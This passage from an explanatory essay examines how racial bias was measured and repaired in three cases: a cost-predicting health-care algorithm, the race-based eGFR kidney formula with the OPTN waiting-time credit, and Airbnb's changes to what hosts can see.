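*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* reports a simulation that removed the disparity by replacing healthier white patients above the cut-off for extra help with sicker Black patients below it. This raised the share of Black patients among those receiving help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Changing what the model predicted had a smaller effect. In new models trained on the same records, Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the highest-scoring group when the model predicted cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number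 of active chronic conditions. The researchers then worked with the manufacturer on a model that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

These results describe predictions and don't show what happened to the health of patients who gained a place, or how many hospitals switched to a corrected model. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, published in 2026, also notes that the original findings concern a single algorithm at one academic medical centre. The wider use of algorithms continued, and an insurer quoted in *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, from 2023, used them in "almost every aspect of our business", including care management.

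### Who chooses the target

Retraining a model on illness instead of cost is a model-level intervention, but somebody has to decide what the programme is for, and that cannot be determined from the data. Cost is a sensible target if an insurer mainly wants to avoid expensive hospital stays, in which case the disparity follows from the insurer's goal, but it is a poor substitute for illness if the insurer wants to help the sickest patients. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models* places the choice of target at the design stage, before anyone trains a model.

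The choice of goal is best classed as a process-level intervention and the retraining as a model-level one. Neither has much effect alone. A hospital that announces a new goal but keeps leasing the cost model will select the same patients as before, and so will an insurer that buys an illness score but still ranks people by cost.

Illness may not be the best target either. A very sick patient may gain little from extra appointments, while a moderately sick one might avoid a crisis. To do the most good, a programme's managers would predict which patients will benefit from it, and they would probably have to offer some places at random to learn this.

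### How a formula delayed transplants

The kidneys filter a waste product called creatinine from the blood. Doctors usually estimate how well the kidneys are filtering from the creatinine in a blood sample and the patient's age and sex, and call the result the estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR. A healthy young adult has an eGFR above 90. Patients with an eGFR below 15 will eventually need a transplant or dialysis, in which a machine filters the blood.

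From 1999, the standard formula also multiplied the estimate of kidney function by 1.21 if the patient was Black, and its 2009 successor multiplied it by 1.159. In *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation*, Obayemi, Fonteh and colleagues (2026) describe the justification, that Black people have more muscle on average, as a misconception. The multipliers made a Black patient's kidneys look 16 to 21 per cent healthier than those of a white patient with the same blood test, age and sex.

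The race multiplier mattered most around an eGFR of 20. In the US, registered patients start to build up waiting time for a donated kidney when their eGFR falls to 20 or they begin dialysis, and those who have waited longer generally get offers sooner. With the multiplier of 1.159, a Black patient's eGFR reached 20 only when the unadjusted estimate had fallen to about 17.3. Zelnick, Leca and colleagues (2021), in *Association of the Estimated Glomerular Filtration Rate With vs Without a Coefficient*, followed 1,658 Black adults with kidney disease and found that their eGFR reached 20 sooner without the multiplier.

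Nephrologists argued for years over removing race from the formula used to estimate kidney function. Some thought removal would be an unscientific concession to racial justice, while others replied that a yes-or-no race variable had no scientific merit. Zelnick and colleagues found that the common estimates did not match directly measured kidney function well, which gave both sides reason for caution. A joint task force of two kidney organisations recommended a race-free formula in 2021.

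### The ban and the repayment

The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN), which runs the national waiting list, banned race-based estimates for its purposes from 27 July 2022. The ban protected new patients but did not make up the time that existing patients had already lost under the old formula. "You can't just leave them behind," Martha Pavlakis, a former chair of the network's kidney committee, told Medical Xpress (2024).

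The network's board voted unanimously that December to restore the lost time, according to UNOS's *Waiting time adjustment approved for kidney transplant candidates affected by race-based calculation*. Hospitals had a year from 5 January 2023 to search their records, submit corrections and notify every patient on their lists. *Modify Waiting Time for Candidates Affected by Race-Inclusive Estimated Filtration Rate* (Poff, 2022) explains that the plan was originally voluntary because its designers expected large hospitals to object to the work. But the most common comment in the public consultation was that it should be compulsory, so that patients' chances of getting time back would not depend on whether their hospital took part. The designers also considered giving everyone the same credit, but rejected this because the delays varied widely.

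A hypothetical example shows how the correction works. A Black woman has a blood test on 1 December 2020 that gives an estimate of 19 without the multiplier. Her laboratory reports 19 × 1.159 = 22, so her doctor doesn't refer her. Her estimate without the multiplier falls by two points a year, reaching 16 by 1 June 2022. The laboratory reports 18.5, and a hospital registers her that day. When the hospital later finds the 2020 result, it changes her start date to 1 December 2020, 18 months earlier. If patients like her typically wait four years, she can expect a kidney in December 2024 instead of June 2026.

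She qualifies because the multiplier kept her above the threshold. If the oldest test on file had shown 14 with the multiplier and 11 without it, she would have gained nothing, because both numbers are low enough.

Some real corrections were much larger. Good Morning America reported that patient Jazmin Evans's hospital moved her start date from April 2019 back to 2015.

### What happened to waiting times and transplants

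Howell (2024), in *1 Year Waiting Time Modification Monitoring Report*, counted 13,528 patients who had received waiting-time credit by early January 2024. The median gain was 1.7 years, a quarter of registrations gained more than 2.9 years, and the largest gain was 21 years. By June 2025, more than 21,000 patients had gained a total of 51,061 years.

The ban alone seems to have made little immediate difference. OPTN found no large change during the ban's first six months in transplants for Black patients or in the number joining the list (6,629, compared with 6,605 before). Kidney disease progresses slowly, however, so six months may be too short to show an effect. Li (2024), in *2 Year Race-Neutral eGFR Calculations Monitoring Report*, found that Black patients' share of kidney transplants rose from 28.4 per cent in the two years before the ban to 30.2 per cent in the two years after. Most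 of the later period overlapped with the policy of restoring waiting time, so the report cannot separate the effects of the two policies.

Li's figures for the chance of a transplant from a deceased donor within a year of joining the list are a warning against simple before-and-after comparisons:

| Group | Year before the ban | Year after the ban | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 23.7% | 26.9% | +3.2 points |
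| White | 20.6% | 21.8% | +1.2 points |
| Hispanic | 23.0% | 23.9% | +0.9 points |
| Asian | 18.0% | 21.3% | +3.3 points |

Transplant rates rose as much for Asian patients as for Black patients, although the old formula had never penalised Asian patients and they received no credit, so something else was also raising rates at the same time.

Two national analyses deal with this problem better. Lyden, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Early Trends in US Waitlist Outcomes under OPTN Waiting Time Modifications*, compared 166,099 candidates over the 14 months before and after the waiting time modifications began. The deceased-donor transplant rate rose significantly for Black candidates but not for other candidates with similar characteristics and waiting time. Deaths on the waiting list were falling for everyone, with no apparent difference between the groups. The researchers included Howell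 and Poff, who wrote policy or monitoring reports for the network.

A separate team led by the physician Rohan Khazanchi published its results in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in March 2026. HCPLive's *How Rewriting Race-Based GFR Equations Changed Kidney Transplant Access* (2026) gives the main figures for the study's 181,314 candidates. The team used an interrupted time series, projecting the earlier trend forward and checking for a jump when the policy started. Black candidates' transplant rate jumped by 5.3 per 1,000 listings (95 per cent confidence interval 3.5 to 7.0). Other candidates' rate did not change significantly (interval −1.8 to 0.7). Some other event in January 2023 could in principle explain the jump, but it would have had to help only Black candidates.

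The Philadelphia Inquirer's *An effort to remedy harm from a race-based kidney test* (2026) reports that 7,484 of the credited patients received a kidney during the study. Many of them would have received one anyway, so this is not the number of extra transplants.

The gain did not keep growing. In HCPLive's *OPTN Policy Gave Back Time, Increased Transplants for Black Kidney Candidates*, Pranav Garimella of the American Kidney Fund attributes the levelling-off to the end of a one-time repayment. That is plausible, but Khazanchi's team found the same downward trend among other candidates after the jump, so something other than the policy probably contributed.

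### Patients without old blood tests

Most Black candidates received no credit. *Removing race from kidney function algorithm helped more Black patients access transplants* (Oza, 2026) reports that 27 per cent received it. *A Race-Inclusive Policy Kept Many Black Patients Off the Kidney Transplant Waiting* (Glasgow, 2026) describes a study by transplant researcher Jesse Schold, who found credit for 32 per cent of Black candidates' listings, with differences between hospitals.

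Many of the rest had lost no time because of the formula, but some could not prove that they had lost any. Obayemi and colleagues followed 274 Black patients whom Northwestern Medicine in Chicago had to check. Northwestern obtained credit for 109. Another 104 had no suitable laboratory result on file, 26 had already received a transplant, 26 had left the list and 9 had died.

Patients with regular care are more likely to have old blood tests. Others first learn of their disease when their kidneys fail, so they have no earlier results. Khazanchi told Oza that the policy might therefore worsen some inequalities. This difference in access to care also complicates comparisons between credited and uncredited patients. Schold found that credited patients had a higher transplant rate, but people with better access to care might have done better anyway. The jump in Khazanchi's study does not have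 this problem because it covers all Black candidates, with or without credit.

All 230 active kidney programmes had certified by January 2024 that they had finished their searches, but the certificates did not show how thoroughly each hospital had looked. The network's committees had considered making hospitals submit a list of every Black candidate and the decision in each case, but that would have required another consultation and delayed the policy. Poff (2025), in *Monitor Ongoing eGFR Modification Policy Requirements*, sets out tighter rules, which took effect that September. Hospitals must now record which sources they search and tell patients whether they found evidence. They must also have a procedure for confirming each patient's race, because only people registered as Black can get credit. The policy therefore still depends on recording race, even though it removed race from the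 formula.

### Costs to other patients

Kidneys are scarce, so moving one patient up the queue moves others down. An editorial published with Khazanchi's study called fears of this trade-off "faulty zero-sum concerns" because other groups' transplant rates had not fallen. Khazanchi was more careful and noted that more kidneys had become available.

The caution is right, because a group can receive fewer transplants than it otherwise would have even if its rate does not fall. In Li's figures, transplants to non-Black patients rose from 35,303 in the two years before the ban to 38,133 in the two years after. If Black patients' share of transplants had stayed at 28.4 per cent, non-Black patients would have received about 980 more, or 2.6 per cent. Not all of that shift came from the policies, as Black patients' share of new listings also rose a little.

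The better defence of the policy is that other patients had no claim to those places, since they were ahead only because a formula had held Black patients back.

A harder objection is that the credit can cover time before a patient registered, which waiting time based on an eGFR normally cannot. A white patient whose estimate fell to 19 in December 2020 but who registered in June 2022 gets nothing for the interval, while the Black woman in the example gets 18 months. Some committee members made a related argument about patients already on dialysis, that doctors refer people of every race too late. Others answered that an inflated estimate can itself cause a late referral, and the committees tied the credit to the formula by requiring a result that crossed the threshold. But some doctors would not have acted promptly even if they had seen the lower number, so the credit probably overcompensates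 some patients, while those without records get too little.

The policy also does not close the wider racial gap in access to kidney transplants. Using data from before the policies, *Identifying when racial and ethnic disparities arise along the continuum* found that 75.9 per cent of white candidates received a kidney within five years of joining the waiting list, compared with 58.1 per cent of Black candidates. These figures exclude the many patients who never reach the list.

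### What Airbnb's hosts can see

Airbnb hosts can discriminate against guests even when no model is involved. The company controls what hosts know about a guest and how freely they can refuse one. It commissioned a civil rights audit in 2016, and since 2018 it has hidden a guest's profile photograph until the host confirms the booking. Because first names can also suggest race, Airbnb began a test in Oregon that showed hosts only a guest's initials before confirmation, according to Entrepreneur. It also let more guests use Instant Book, which confirms a reservation without asking the host. According to Skift (2022), guests without reviews could use it if they had verified their identity and had no record of breaking the rules, such as by throwing parties. These conditions partly address hosts' worries about letting in strangers.

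Airbnb does not ask users their race. In 2020 it set up Project Lighthouse, which records the race that someone might perceive from a guest's first name and photograph. Airbnb designed the project around anonymised records because outsiders or employees could misuse such data, a risk described by HKS Spotlight. The main measure is the booking success rate, the share of requests that end in a confirmed reservation.

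Fortune (2022) reports that in a sample of 750,000 requests from 2021, the rate was 91.4 per cent for guests perceived as Black, 93.4 per cent for those perceived as Latino or Asian, and 94.1 per cent for those perceived as white. *Airbnb's Quest to Tackle Racial Discrimination* (Suddath, 2024) reports that by December 2024 Airbnb had halved the gap between Black and white guests, and that Black guests' rate was almost 95 per cent.

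The apparent size of the improvement depends on the metric. The impact ratio was already 0.97 in 2021, far above the usual warning threshold of 0.80. But Black guests' requests failed 1.46 times as often as white guests' that year, at 8.6 per cent compared with 5.9 per cent. If the later success rates were about 95.0 and 96.35 per cent, Black guests' requests still failed about 1.37 times as often. The gap in percentage points halved mainly because failures became rarer for both groups.

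In its *2024 Project Lighthouse Update* (2024), Airbnb assesses its own work and credits the improvement only "in part" to its changes. The first published rates date from three years after Airbnb hid the photographs, so they cannot be used to measure the effect of that change. They also cover only whether a booking succeeds. Skift points out that the data released in 2022 did not include the stay itself or customer support.

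An outsider could learn more by sending hosts matched requests under different names. Researchers could also make a good comparison using the Oregon test if they had booking success rates for Oregon and neighbouring states from before and after initials replaced names.

### Authority, compulsion and repair

| | Health-care algorithm | Kidney transplants | Airbnb |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who could make the change | The hospital or insurer for the goal, the vendor for the model | The national transplant network | The company |
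| Compulsory | No, the vendor cooperated by choice | Yes, for every kidney programme | Not for Airbnb, but hosts had to accept the hidden photographs |
| Repaired past harm | No, it corrected future scores | Partly, for patients still waiting | No, it changed future bookings |
| Evidence of an effect | New predictions from past records | National comparisons of Black and other candidates over time | The company's own rates, which begin after it hid the photographs |

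The transplant network had an unusual advantage because it controlled the whole queue. A hospital that ignored the queue's order could not switch to another list, whereas an insurer can buy another vendor's cost-based score. Airbnb has similar control over its own website, but nobody outside the company required it to set a target or keep publishing results, as the court settlement required Meta to do.

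The kidney policy was also easier to study because it was compulsory. It applied to every hospital from the same date, so researchers could look for a jump across the whole country. If the scheme had stayed voluntary, the hospitals that joined would probably have been those with better records and more staff, and their patients might have done better even without it.

Repair was possible because the harm could be measured as time in a queue, and because many laboratories had printed both versions of the estimate on the same report. Employers and lenders seldom have an equivalent measure or record. A rejected job applicant has no place in a queue that the firm could later adjust, and the job may have gone to someone else years ago.
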